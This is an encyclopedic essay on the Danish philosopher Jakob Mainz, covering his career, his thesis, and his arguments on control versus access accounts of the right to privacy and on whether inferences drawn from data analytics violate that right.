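# Jakob Mainz on the right to privacy, inference and AI

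## Career, collaborators and the debate he joined

Jakob Thrane Mainz is a Danish philosopher who has written mainly about privacy and the ethics of artificial intelligence. Much of his work is about what a person, company or state has to do to violate someone's right to privacy. He is best known for arguing that inferring new facts about people does not violate that right, as long as whoever draws the inference obtained the underlying information legitimately. He developed these ideas as a doctoral student at Aalborg University, continued at Aarhus University, and then moved to the drug company Novo Nordisk to work on AI governance.

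### Education and posts

All of Mainz's degrees are in applied philosophy from Aalborg. He studied for his bachelor's degree from 2013 to 2016 and his master's from 2016 to 2018, then began his doctorate in 2018 (Mainz 2021). He submitted his doctoral thesis, *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, in July 2021. Jørn Sønderholm of Aalborg supervised it, with Frej Klem Thomsen of Aarhus as assistant supervisor. Seluxit, a private company, paid for part of the doctorate and the university paid for the rest. The examiners were Simon Laumann Jørgensen of Aalborg, who chaired the committee, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen of Aarhus and Reuben Binns of Oxford. In the same year, the journal *Res Publica* gave its postgraduate paper prize to one of the papers in the thesis, "An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy".

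The affiliations on his papers show his later moves. In July 2020 he was still at Aalborg, the affiliation that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), *Too Much Info*, lists for both him and his co-author. By August 2022, when a journal accepted Mainz (2022), *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, he was at Aarhus with funding from the Carlsberg Foundation. The funding very probably came from the grant described in the foundation's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2020). That grant gave the Aarhus philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring 3,792,510 kroner for a project on how human decisions change when people rely on accurate algorithms that nobody can explain.

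By June 2023 Mainz had moved to Novo Nordisk, which *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring 2023) lists as his affiliation. *Algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Bjerring and Mainz 2024) still lists him at Aarhus, possibly only because he was there when they wrote it. An undated conference page, Pharma IQ's *Jakob Mainz*, gives his title as Director of AI Governance at Novo Nordisk.

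He seems to have published less academic work since then. The repository PhilArchive listed twenty works under his name in September 2025. Several were marked as forthcoming, and none had a date later than 2024.

### The thesis

The thesis consists of five introductory chapters and six papers. Mainz had planned to study the moral implications of internet-connected devices and very large data sets, but halfway through the doctorate he dropped the devices and turned to data analytics. Early in 2019 he and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt, a fellow doctoral student, spent three weeks in Amsterdam visiting the privacy scholar Beate Rössler. There they developed the idea of Negative Control, roughly the ability to stop anyone who tries to access one's information. Three of the six papers depend on this idea.

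Mainz uses "data analytics" to mean using statistical patterns in large data sets to infer or predict facts about individuals. He deliberately leaves the term loose, because his arguments depend only on the technique correlating pieces of information accurately and producing new information that nobody supplied. He notes that analysts can infer a person's political views, creditworthiness or health from details as trivial as the car they drive, the groceries they buy or the friends they have. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, insurers use them to set premiums, and authorities use them to judge whether a prisoner who applies for parole is likely to reoffend.

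Mainz admits that all these institutions already made guesses about "people like you", but machine learning has changed the scale, speed and accuracy of those guesses. It has also made one person's openness matter more to others. If enough customers disclose their habits, an insurer can draw conclusions about somebody who disclosed nothing. Solon Barocas and Karen Levy call this a privacy dependency, where one person's disclosures let others learn personal things about someone else. Mainz uses the point against people who say they do not mind being watched. He thinks they may be right about themselves, but that possible harm to others still gives them a pro tanto reason for restraint, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh.

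Two of the six papers apply these ideas to particular practices, one to inference and one to elections. In another, Mainz responds to the philosopher Francis Cheneval, who had argued that John Locke's theory of property implies that people own the data about them. Mainz replies that this argument runs into a dilemma. He concedes that if he is wrong about data ownership, talk of privacy rights may be empty, and philosophers should perhaps replace it with talk of property.

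Mainz admits that his papers do not all fit together. He worries most that the Negative Control papers and the paper on inference cannot both be right, or are at least in tension, and he left the problem for another occasion. He also repeats a remark he heard through Thomsen, which Lippert-Rasmussen probably made half in jest, that a philosopher need only be consistent within a single paper. Mainz wrote or co-wrote fifteen papers during his three-year doctorate, and later thought he should have put quality over quantity.

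### Collaborators

Mainz has written most of his work with co-authors, who changed as his subject did. In the early period, he and Uhrenfeldt wrote *Too Much Info* and a later defence of it. Uhrenfeldt was also working on the secret ballot, which led the two of them and Sønderholm to write one paper on how someone could lawfully buy an election and another on how AI weakens the secrecy of the vote. Mainz and Sønderholm also wrote on other topics, including what the world's rich owe to the poor and whether driving voters to the polling station amounts to paying them to vote.

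Lauritz Munch, a philosopher at Aarhus, began as a critic of Mainz's work and later became his co-author. After *Too Much Info* appeared, Munch and another critic, Björn Lundgren, independently published almost identical counterexamples to Negative Control. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answered both in the same journal. By the time Mainz finished his thesis, he and Munch had a joint paper under review defending an account of what it is to have privacy, which they call the Hybrid View. They went on to write two papers about privacy dependencies. They also continued to disagree. In the inference paper, Mainz thanks Munch for comments but also names Munch's work as a possible objection, which he does not try to answer in full.

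With Bjerring, Mainz turned to automated decisions, especially in medicine. Bjerring, Munch and Mainz wrote on whether a hospital may prefer a fast or cheap system to a more accurate doctor, and on when people have a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They also wrote on responsibility gaps, which are harmful outcomes of automated decisions for which no person is properly responsible. Munch has continued to work on responsibility gaps. According to Aarhus University's *Knudsen and Munch awarded 3.2 million DKK for research*, he and Nicolai Knudsen have won a grant to study them.

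### Having privacy and having a right to it

Scholars usually trace the academic discussion of privacy to 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by newspapers and popular photography, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* for a right "to be let alone". American courts adopted the idea, and from the 1960s the Supreme Court extended it to decisions about contraception and abortion. Many philosophers think this extension confuses privacy with liberty. Mainz sets it aside and deals with informational privacy, which concerns what others can find out about a person. The philosophical dispute he joined goes back largely to a 1975 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson.

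Mainz blames much of the confusion in that dispute on writers who fail to say whether they mean the condition of privacy, which is the state of being private, or the right to it. The right to privacy, as he uses the phrase, is a moral claim against other people concerning one's personal information, and it can exist whether or not any law protects it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt illustrate the difference with a woman who invites strangers into her home to observe her. She now has less privacy, but the strangers have not violated her right to privacy, because she waived it by inviting them in.

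A violation of the right to privacy need not lead to any further harm. Suppose a hacker opens a patient's medical file, discovers that the patient has cancer, tells nobody and never uses the information. Many theorists hold that the hacker has still violated the patient's right to privacy, even if the patient never finds out.

Julie Inness, among others, rejects such a sharp separation. She treats privacy as a moral notion from the start, which leaves no neutral condition to describe. Mainz replies mostly by appealing to ordinary usage, since we can say that someone has lost privacy without implying that anybody did wrong. That seems right about the woman and her visitors. His reply doesn't settle how the condition and the right are connected, but he thinks they must be, since otherwise it would be hard to see why the right is a right to *privacy* in particular.

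Mainz writes about what privacy is and which acts violate the right to it, but he deliberately leaves open what justifies the right. One common view is that it protects autonomy, because people who know too much about us can narrow or manipulate our choices. Another is that it protects us from the risk of later harm, as when an insurer gets hold of a medical record and raises the premium beyond what the patient can pay. Mainz takes neither side, though he recognizes that his position may conflict with a strict version of the second view. If people have a right only over information that others are likely to use against them, his account of violations is probably too broad.

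### How he argues

Mainz devotes a chapter of the thesis to his method, which is the usual one in analytic political philosophy. He assumes that moral statements can be true or false, and he looks for what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This means starting with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and revising one or the other where they clash until they fit. In the wider form of the method, background theories must fit as well, and they may be revised too. In *Too Much Info*, for example, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt start from a definition of when someone violates the right to privacy, test it on cases, and revise it until they reach a fourth version. They then check that it is compatible with the main theories of what rights are. They claim only that the result is more stable than its rival, not that it is final.

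The cases are mostly thought experiments, which let a philosopher separate the features that matter from the incidental details of real events. Philosophers disagree about how strange such cases may be. Jakob Elster argues that our intuitions are no guide to cases that could not plausibly occur in the world as it is. Lippert-Rasmussen, later one of Mainz's examiners, once built an argument on people born with two hundred arms and legs. Mainz sees nothing wrong with outlandish examples in principle, but keeps them to a minimum because some readers find them off-putting.

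His other main tool is reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a theory by showing that it has a false consequence. The woman who invites observers can illustrate this. If every loss of privacy violated the right to privacy, her guests would be violating hers. They are not, so a loss of privacy is not enough for a violation.

All of this relies heavily on intuitions. Mainz holds that a considered moral judgment deserves trust unless there is some reason to doubt it, though he grants that evolution, bias and tiredness can distort it. Disagreement is a harder problem. Charles Fried thought it absurd to say that a man alone on a desert island has privacy, since he has nobody to let in or keep out. Mainz finds it perfectly sensible. Neither can prove the other wrong by describing the example again, and Mainz suspects that such differences partly explain why philosophers arrive at different theories.

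### Why the choice of account matters

The dispute over the right to privacy is mainly between two accounts. On the control account, a person's right to privacy is violated when she involuntarily loses control over access to her personal information. On the access account, someone else must also actually access the information.

In most everyday cases, the control and access accounts hardly differ in their verdicts, since people who take information usually look at it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt point out that the accounts seem to differ greatly over bulk surveillance, using an example from the access theorist Kevin Macnish. Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting large amounts of personal data about American citizens. Suppose the agency stores much of this data without any analyst ever opening it. If the control account is correct, the agency violates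 the rights of millions of people by collecting the data, because they no longer control who gets at it. If the access account is correct, it violates the rights only of those whose information somebody at the agency, or elsewhere, actually accesses. Access theorists seem to mean that a person accesses information by coming to know or otherwise grasp some of its content, so a stored record that nobody reads would not count.

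Someone who accepts the control account can object to bulk collection itself, while someone who accepts the access account will care more about who may open the files and under what conditions. Bulk collection may still be wrong on the access account, for instance because it invites abuse, and Mainz allows that some wrongs to do with privacy may not violate the right to it. But the complaint would be different and might call for different rules.

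Mainz and Uhrenfeldt cautiously favor the control account, claiming that there is a pro tanto reason to prefer it. But even the verdict on the NSA depends on what it takes to lose control of information, and they found that writers on privacy use the word "control" in quite different senses.

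## Control, access and what privacy is, 2020 to 2023

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt begin with versions of the control and access accounts that they expect most writers on either side to accept. Both versions involve a person involuntarily losing control over "unwanted" access to her information. The access account also requires that someone actually access the information. If being able to access it were enough, the access account would become a kind of control account, since a person loses some control over her information as soon as somebody else can get at it.

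They use Adam Moore as their model of a control theorist. Moore imagines a snooper who X-rays someone's safe but has no short-term memory and immediately forgets what was inside. Moore thinks the snooper still violated the owner's right to privacy, because he crossed a boundary without justification. But he thinks a couple whose shouting can be heard from the street through their open windows have waived that right, because they could have closed the windows.

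### Three kinds of control

Whether Moore's verdicts support the control account depends on what "control" means. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish three senses, which they model on three ideas of freedom. Isaiah Berlin separated negative freedom, the absence of interference, from positive freedom, the ability to do things. Philip Pettit later argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. The corresponding kinds of control are:

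- Positive Control, which a person has if she tries, or could try, to give someone access to her information and succeeds.
- Negative Control, which she has if she is capable of preventing someone who attempts to access the information from accessing it.
- Republican Control, which she has if the other person is not able to get access at all.

They argue that only a loss of Negative Control can violate the right to privacy. To rule out Positive Control, they describe two co-workers, Smith and Jones. Smith likes to talk about his sex life. When he is about to start another story, Jones puts his fingers in his ears, and Smith tells the story anyway. Smith has tried to give Jones access to personal information and failed, so he lacks Positive Control. If that were enough, Jones would have violated Smith's right to privacy by refusing to listen, which is absurd.

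The access account needs the same correction. Suppose Peter was in the room all along, unnoticed, and later tells Jones the story. Jones now has the information, and Smith had no Positive Control over whether he got it, so Jones would count as a violator on the access account too. The obvious culprit is Peter, who eavesdropped, and Smith lost Negative Control to him.

Republican Control is too demanding. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbor who invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The people next door lose Republican Control as soon as the device works, but Thomson thought the neighbor does not violate their right to privacy until he points it at their house. She meant this as an objection to the control account. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt agree with her verdict but reply that her objection does not apply to Negative Control, which the people next door don't lose until the neighbor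 attempts to look.

### The diary and the wiretap

They make two more corrections before testing the accounts. One is to delete the word "unwanted". In one example, a nervous man tells a friend how he would like to apologize to a woman he has hurt. She eavesdrops out of spite and later tells him she overheard, and he is relieved that he no longer has to face her. He would have welcomed the eavesdropping if asked, but she has still violated his right to privacy.

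The other correction comes from Kevin Macnish, who imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find that a stranger has it. She tells him she has kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it. Macnish had no control over the diary while he was away, but nobody violated his right to privacy. He concludes that a violation requires access.

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept the verdict but explain it differently. They imagine a storm that blows a diary out of a half-closed bag and onto the sidewalk, where it lands open. A pedestrian picks it up for the owner and cannot avoid reading some of it. The owner has lost control and someone has accessed the information, but there is no violation. They infer that in both cases there is no violation because no other agent is responsible for the loss of control. The storm example does show that loss of control and access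 together are not enough for a violation, but not that Macnish was wrong about the coffee shop, where the stranger's restraint may be a separate reason why nobody violated his right.

In the final version of the control account, a person's right to privacy is violated if and only if she involuntarily loses Negative Control over access to her personal information because of something another agent does and is responsible for. The final access account also requires that someone actually access the information. A person need not lose control with respect to everyone. If the law forced people to hand personal information to one of fifty companies, letting them choose the company would not remove the violation. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept that democratic states therefore constantly infringe privacy rights by looking at people's finances or medical records, but think this can be justifiable.

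In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's test case, Smith secretly taps his neighbor Jones's telephone with a device that leaves Jones's property rights intact. Jones is on vacation for several months and never uses the phone. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think that Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy. The control account can explain why, since Smith attempts to listen, Jones cannot stop him, and Smith is responsible. The access account cannot, because there are no conversations for Smith to hear. Smith might learn that nobody is using the phone, but Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer that he would have violated Jones's right even if the tap had broken down and he had learned nothing. They expect access theorists to object that the case is rigged, and invite them to produce an equally strong one for the access account.

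All this requires that a person can lose Negative Control without anyone gaining access. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt recognize that this is open to doubt. Negative Control concerns attempts to get access, and one would expect an attempt that the owner cannot stop to succeed. They reply that an attempt can also fail by luck, as Smith's does. That seems right, but the wiretap is an awkward example, because Jones has no conversations and it is unclear which information he has lost control over. A better example would be a burglar who photographs a diary and loses the camera before looking at the pictures. It is also less clear than they suggest that citizens lose Negative Control over data that the NSA collects and nobody reads. Unless collecting data is already an attempt to access it, the NSA, like Thomson's neighbor before he points the device, has not yet attempted access.

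### Two critics with the same counterexample

Munch (2021), in *Why ‘Negative Control’ is a Dead End*, described a case in which Jones has a better device than Smith's. It shows Jones that Smith is tapping the phone and lets him stop the tap by pressing a button, but he does not press it. Jones can prevent access, so he keeps Negative Control. Smith still seems to violate Jones's right, just as an attacker violates the rights of a victim who could have fought him off. Jones's failure to press the button does not show that he wanted Smith to listen, since people fail to act for many reasons. Lundgren, in *Confusion and the Role of Intuitions in the Debate*, independently described a nearly identical case, in which Jones has a machine that keeps Smith off the line.

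Munch also points out that Negative Control, as defined, seems to exist only while somebody is attempting to get access, so Smith would deprive Jones of control by leaving him alone. Munch suggests that in all these cases Jones has a moral power to decide whether Smith's conduct wrongs him, because Jones can give Smith permission. But people have that power over any right they can waive, so that power cannot explain what is distinctive about privacy.

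In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) concede that both counterexamples are genuine and sketch a new definition, adapted from *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* (Mainz 2021). Under this definition, a person has Negative Control with respect to someone else if the other person does not try to access her information, or tries and fails because of her deliberate efforts to stop him, random circumstances or his own incompetence.

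The new definition handles Munch's case. Smith attempts to listen and succeeds, so Jones has lost Negative Control even though he could have pressed the button. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt compare Jones to the owner of a painting who decides not to fend off a burglar. They still need to say that Jones's loss is involuntary, but declining to resist is plausibly not the same as volunteering. The definition also avoids the odd result that control exists only during an attempt. Their treatment of Lundgren's case is less clear. They first grant that Smith violates Jones's right, then say in a footnote that there is no violation if Jones's machine blocks the tap.

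The new definition also undermines their original argument. Under it, Jones keeps Negative Control in the original wiretap case because his vacation is a random circumstance, so Smith does not violate his right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept this verdict in another footnote, but for a different reason, because they now think that nobody can violate the right to privacy without diminishing someone's privacy. They say that Smith attempts to violate Jones's right and fails, and that the attempt is wrong in itself. This is sensible, but an access theorist can say the same. The reply therefore keeps the idea of Negative Control but gives up their main reason for preferring the control account.

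Lundgren had suggested that access theorists could also deal with the wiretap by saying that the right protects people against substantial risks of access as well as actual access, a view he defends in *How we can make sense of control-based intuitions for limited access-conceptions*. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt object with an example. A woman sees her neighbor about to peep into her bedroom and closes the curtains, which are so old that they may well fall down, but they hold. On Lundgren's view the neighbor has violated her right, because the risk was substantial, whereas it seems more natural to say that he tried and failed. That is a fair point against Lundgren, but an ordinary access account also implies that the neighbor didn't violate her right.

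### How control collapses into access

The Indirect Argument paper is about the condition of privacy, not the right to it. Mainz starts from David Matheson's version of the control account, on which a person has privacy about a fact, relative to someone else, if and only if she controls whether that person knows it. Some critics of control accounts argue that people can lose privacy while remaining in control. William Parent's example is someone who tells a friend intimate things. Others argue that people can lack control but keep their privacy. Daniel Farber's example is a flasher whom the law forbids to expose himself, and Steve Matthews's is a man who loses the ability to speak just as he is about to tell his friends about his love life. Jeffrey Reiman points out that people can have privacy at home even though burglars can break in.

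Mainz thinks Negative Control can answer all the counterexamples. He adds that a person loses Negative Control if she voluntarily lets someone access the information. Parent's talkative friend does that, so his privacy diminishes, as it should. The flasher and the man struck dumb lose only Positive Control, and the homeowner lacks only Republican Control. Mainz works through eight counterexamples and believes the same answers would work for the rest.

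He then uses this success to argue against the control account. As he now defines Negative Control, a person loses it only when someone tries to access the information and succeeds, or when the owner voluntarily lets someone access it. Both involve access, so the improved control account and the access account give the same result in every case, and an access theorist can insist that access explains the loss of privacy.

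Agreement about cases does not by itself show which account explains them better, since a control theorist could insist just as firmly that loss of control explains them. Mainz claims only that an access theorist can say that access explains them. The best reason to prefer the access account is probably that it is much simpler. A referee complained that the collapse was unsurprising because Mainz had written access into the definition. He replied that this was the point, because removing the parts about access brings back the old counterexamples.

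The agreement may not be quite complete. If a friend of Jones's cuts Smith's wire, Smith fails, but not because of Jones's efforts or Smith's own incompetence, and not obviously by chance. Read literally, the definition implies that Jones has lost Negative Control even though nobody has accessed anything. Mainz leaves such details for another occasion and says that any resulting counterexamples are the control theorist's problem.

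Leonhard Menges offers control theorists a way to avoid the collapse. On his account, a person has privacy as long as she is the right kind of source of any flow of information about her. People who freely tell others their secrets therefore keep their privacy. Mainz responds by imagining a town whose residents live in brick houses and are all wiretapped against their will. They choose to move into glass houses, and the eavesdroppers stand outside, where they can see and hear everything. Because the residents now share the information by choice, Menges's account implies that moving has given them more privacy. That is hard to believe, but Menges has already accepted that voluntary sharing does not diminish privacy, and the example mainly makes that commitment more vivid.

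### Can control define the right if access defines privacy?

In his thesis, Mainz combines the two lines of work by defining the condition of privacy in terms of access and the right to privacy in terms of control. On his account, people have privacy to the extent that others do not access their personal information, and their right to privacy is violated if and only if they lack Negative Control.

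Lundgren (2020), in *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control*, had argued that control cannot define the right to privacy unless it also defines privacy, because privacy is what the right is a right to. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply with the example of a stolen car. The thief possesses the car but has no right to control it, while the owner still has that right but no longer possesses the car. Owning a car includes a right to possess it, and we can explain that right in terms of control without explaining possession in the same way. This seems to be a good answer to Lundgren.

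But it does not show that control makes any difference to which acts are violations. Mainz holds that every violation involves a loss of privacy and that every loss of privacy involves access. On his view, then, every violation involves access, as access theorists had already said. He comes close to admitting this when he writes that the reply to Munch and Lundgren backtracks, and shows that an access account like Thomson's is compatible with a certain control account. The two accounts are compatible if control describes what kind of right people have and nobody violates that right without access. But this combination is inconsistent with *Too Much Info*, which is also part of the thesis and in which the wiretap is still a violation.

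The combination also depends on the claim that a violation of the right to privacy requires a loss of privacy. Munch later denied this in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, arguing that the NSA might have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy.

Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, argues that philosophers rely too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions in defining the right to privacy, though Powell allows that these may be suitable for defining the concept. When defining the right, philosophers can also ask which values it protects. Powell takes these to be autonomy, non-domination and the capacity for relationships, and argues that they favor understanding the right as control over privacy. This control includes the ability to block access to information and some claims to disclose it.

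The criticism applies fairly strongly to Mainz. He and Uhrenfeldt based their case for the control account on a judgment about the wiretap that they withdrew a year later. Because he leaves open what justifies the right, he had no account of its value to fall back on when they changed their minds. Powell also includes a claim to disclose information, which resembles the Positive Control that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt had excluded. But this claim might only forbid others to silence Smith, without obliging Jones to listen to Smith's stories.

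### The Hybrid View

If access defines privacy, it matters what counts as access. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *To Believe, or Not to Believe*, argue that most writers assume what they call the Belief-Based View. On this view, a person has privacy about something with respect to someone else if and only if the other person lacks a warranted belief about it. A warranted belief is roughly one that the evidence justifies. Matheson thinks only knowledge diminishes privacy, while others think weaker kinds of justified belief also do, though perhaps to a lesser degree. The Hybrid View adds perception, so that a person has privacy about something if and only if the other person neither has a warranted belief about it nor perceives it.

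Munch and Mainz's main example is a drunk man who X-rays a woman's safe and sees a nude photo of her inside. He knows that he tends to hallucinate when drunk, so he dismisses what he sees, although it is accurate. He forms no belief about what she looks like naked, but she still seems to have lost privacy. Someone who thinks privacy loss depends on beliefs might reply that he had good evidence, whether or not he believed it. Munch and Mainz answer that he did not, because someone with strong reasons to distrust his senses is not justified in relying on them. This version improves on the one in Mainz's thesis, where the man simply believes that he is hallucinating, perhaps unreasonably.

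Munch and Mainz do not give a full theory of perception, but they rely on the idea that a perception lasts only as long as the thing perceived keeps causing it. Someone who looks away from a bird stops seeing it but usually goes on believing that it is there. They also allow that perceiving may require understanding, in which case a man who opens a diary in a language he cannot read sees the letters but does not perceive what the writer wrote. They find it unclear whether a sleepwalker who "sees" someone naked perceives anything, and equally unclear whether the other person loses privacy. They take this parallel as indirect support for their view.

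An account of privacy loss that covered only perception would also be too narrow. If a man hears from a third party that a woman has a mental illness, she loses privacy to him even though he has not perceived her illness. She also loses privacy if he infers the illness from other things he knows, although Mainz denies that this inference violates her right to privacy when the man obtained his information legitimately.

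The Hybrid View also helps to explain why it can be wrong to look twice. Suppose someone X-rays a safe, learns what is in it, and later X-rays it again. The second look seems to be another violation, although the snooper may learn nothing new. If a violation requires a loss of privacy, the Belief-Based View has trouble explaining why the second look is one. On the Hybrid View, the owner loses privacy because the snooper perceives the contents again.

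Steven Davis has argued that beliefs can explain such cases, because each look gives the snooper a new belief about what is in the safe at that moment. Munch and Mainz reply that another look need not add a new belief. If the looks are seconds apart, and the snooper knows that the owner is away and the safe is secure, he already believes that the contents will be the same. They add the case of a thief who has studied a stolen pornographic picture of someone and puts it face down on a table. He gains a new belief about where the picture is, and another when he turns it over and looks again. If new beliefs were what mattered, looking at the back would be as bad as looking at the front.

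That seems a convincing answer to Davis. But the argument from looking twice still rests on the assumption that a violation requires a loss of privacy, which Munch has since rejected. The drunk man is a better case for the Hybrid View, because the judgment that the woman has lost privacy does not depend on any view about her rights.

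## Inferring personal facts from other information, 2020 to 2023

People who worry about what companies learn from personal data sometimes propose making each person the owner of the data about her. Francis Cheneval argues for this from Locke's claims that people own themselves and come to own unowned things by mixing their labor with them, as long as they leave enough for others. He hopes that people could then sell their data and that the proceeds could help finance pensions. He also thinks that companies that process the data come to own a share of it.

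In his 2020 reply, Mainz argues that Cheneval cannot base ownership of personal data on both labor and self-ownership. Suppose a famous actor tells a friend over dinner that he has terminal cancer, and the friend, a journalist, secretly transcribes the conversation and sells it to a tabloid. If labor creates ownership, the journalist owns the data because he did the work, and the actor, who recorded nothing, owns none of it. If the actor owns the data because he owns himself, the journalist gains no ownership by transcribing it, just as a doctor does not come to own part of a patient's body by working on it. But then Cheneval can no longer explain how companies earn their share. Mainz thinks Cheneval would do best to rely on self-ownership alone, although he would have to show that data about a person are part of that person.

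The dilemma may not be a serious problem for Cheneval, since people who own their data could still sell companies a share by contract, as Mainz grants in a note. Mainz himself defends markets in which buyers pay people for access to information about them, and he thinks these markets can work without anyone owning the information. But if people do not own the data about them, they need some other ground, most obviously the right to privacy, for objecting when a company uses data to work out things they never disclosed.

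### The Inference Principle

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz argues that the right to privacy often gives people no ground to object when others infer personal facts about them. According to his Inference Principle, whoever obtains information legitimately, meaning in a morally acceptable way, may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The principle applies to companies and states as well as individuals, and to all information, personal or not. In his thesis, Mainz made the stronger claim that the inference itself is legitimate. In the published version, he claims only that it does not violate the right to privacy, so it could still be wrong for another reason.

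Mainz's main example involves two neighbors, Jones and Tim. Jones tells Tim all about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases and finds that people with that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. The model calculates that Jones very probably does too, and it is right. Jones did not know that anyone could work this out from his truck, and he did not want Tim to know. Mainz thinks that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy, because Jones chose to tell him about the truck and the rest of the data was public.

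Mainz accepts that the inference reduces Jones's privacy but denies that it violates his right to privacy. If a company's software drew the same conclusion and nobody looked at it, Jones might not lose any privacy.

The example has some basis in fact. Mainz cites a 2017 study by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that used Google Street View to link cars to voting, although it estimated the makeup of neighborhoods, which is easier than predicting how one neighbor votes. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a model could infer something more intimate, people's sexual orientation, from pictures of their faces. If such a model is accurate, the Inference Principle implies that an employer would not violate an employee's right to privacy by running it on a photograph she had posted publicly. That is much harder to accept than Tim's inference from the truck.

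### The argument from legitimate steps

Mainz models the principle on Robert Nozick's theory of justice. Nozick held that whether a distribution of goods is just depends on how it came about, not on who has what. If people started from a just distribution and took only just steps, the result is just, however unequal. Mainz thinks the same is true of inferred information. Whether Tim violated Jones's right depends on how Tim found out, not on whether Jones minds. If every step was legitimate, it is hard to see how a violation could have occurred.

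Nozick's theory is controversial, but Mainz argues that the usual objections to it do not apply to information. Many people find it unjust that some have far more money than others, but hardly anyone finds it unjust that one acquaintance knows more about us than another. One person's use of information also leaves just as much for everyone else.

Mainz's opponents deny that inferring is itself a legitimate step, and the parallel does not show that it is. He defends it mainly on two other grounds. First, violating someone's rights merely by thinking seems impossible, or at least very odd. A person with racist thoughts violates nobody's rights until he acts on them. Mainz adds that readers who disagree can still accept his verdict on Tim, whose computer made the inference for him. Second, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that we can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening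 to him, but not simply by knowing something about him. If knowing is never a violation, any violation must lie in how the person came to know.

This still leaves the main question open. Inferring, like looking, is a way of coming to know something, and Thomson's remark does not settle which of the two Tim's calculation resembles more. Some philosophers also reject the claim about thoughts. Munch's doctoral thesis, *Don't Look* (2021), defends the possibility that privacy rights bear directly on what we ought to believe, though he admits this depends on controversial claims about knowledge and evidence.

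The principle implies that an inference can violate the right to privacy only if the person or company gathered the underlying information illegitimately. It does not determine whether an inference from such information is a further violation. Mainz is willing to concede that companies and governments have obtained much of their data illegitimately, and that their inferences from it are illegitimate too.

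How much the principle permits depends on what counts as legitimate, and Mainz deliberately leaves that open. In a footnote he considers someone who asks another person for harmless-looking facts because he knows that he can infer something sensitive from them and that the other person does not realize this. Mainz suggests that the asker may have obtained the facts by deception, in which case the principle does not protect him. Many companies collect trivial data for much the same reason. If they count as deceivers, the principle permits far less commercial data analytics than it first appears to.

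### Annabel's DNA

Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson defend the opposing view in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019). They think people give up their right to privacy over a fact only if they intend to make that fact public. Thomson had claimed that someone who absentmindedly leaves a picture of herself lying around can waive her right that others not look at it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people waive a right only when they mean to, just as a driver who forgets her keys in the car has not given the car away.

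They imagine a famous actress, Annabel, who has a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. To promote medical research, she donates her DNA and posts it online under her name, not knowing that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, finds it and tells the newspapers. Annabel agreed to let people see her DNA, but she never decided to tell anyone about her illness, and it seems wrong to treat her as if she had. If the right to privacy is meant to let people decide what others learn about them, her limited knowledge of genetics seems a poor reason for it to stop protecting her.

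The case would test the Inference Principle better if Brian had kept the result to himself. Much of what seems wrong is that he told the newspapers, and the principle covers only drawing inferences, not publishing them. Rumbold and Wilson also consider a case without publication, in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her condition from the stories she tells. They find it surprising that Holmes would infringe her right just by trying to work this out, but they accept that he would if he knows she is trying to keep the condition private.

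Mainz answers that people can waive rights unintentionally. He borrows the point from Munch, who notes that if consent is an act of communication, what someone communicates can differ from what she intends. That seems right, but it does not obviously help with Annabel's case. By posting her DNA, she communicated that others might read it. Mainz needs a further argument to show that she also communicated consent to a diagnosis she did not know was possible.

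He also replies that Rumbold and Wilson's view would create strange duties to avoid learning things. Suppose that when Jones moves in, Tim already knows how trucks correlate with votes, and knows that he won't be able to avoid inferring Jones's vote from his truck. On their view, Tim has at least a pro tanto duty to look away when Jones drives home and to cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, even though Jones wants him to know about it. Someone who has all the relevant facts but lacks the logical skill to combine them might even have a duty not to take a logic course.

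Rumbold and Wilson say that the duty lapses when a person cannot help drawing the inference. Mainz replies that Tim can avoid drawing it, because he knows in advance what will happen and can keep from seeing the truck. Rumbold and Wilson could also say that such a duty would demand too much. But Mainz points out that objections of this kind usually excuse people from doing more once they have done a great deal, such as rescuing many strangers, rather than from doing anything at all.

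Rumbold and Wilson could respond better by limiting the duty to deliberate attempts to infer. They already say that Holmes infringes Annabel's right insofar as he tries to deduce her condition. On this version, a neighbor who cannot help noticing what a truck suggests does nothing wrong, but Tim, who trained a model to find out how Jones votes, may have violated Jones's right if he knew that Jones wanted to keep it private. Mainz could still object that this makes some deliberate thinking a violation, but his examples about covering one's ears would no longer apply.

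### People who disclosed nothing

Annabel and Jones supplied some of the information themselves. But Facebook has kept "shadow profiles" of people who never joined, which include facts inferred from what its users have shared. It might infer a non-user's politics from her friends' politics, since friends often vote alike. She has told Facebook nothing, so she cannot have waived her right to privacy by disclosing information.

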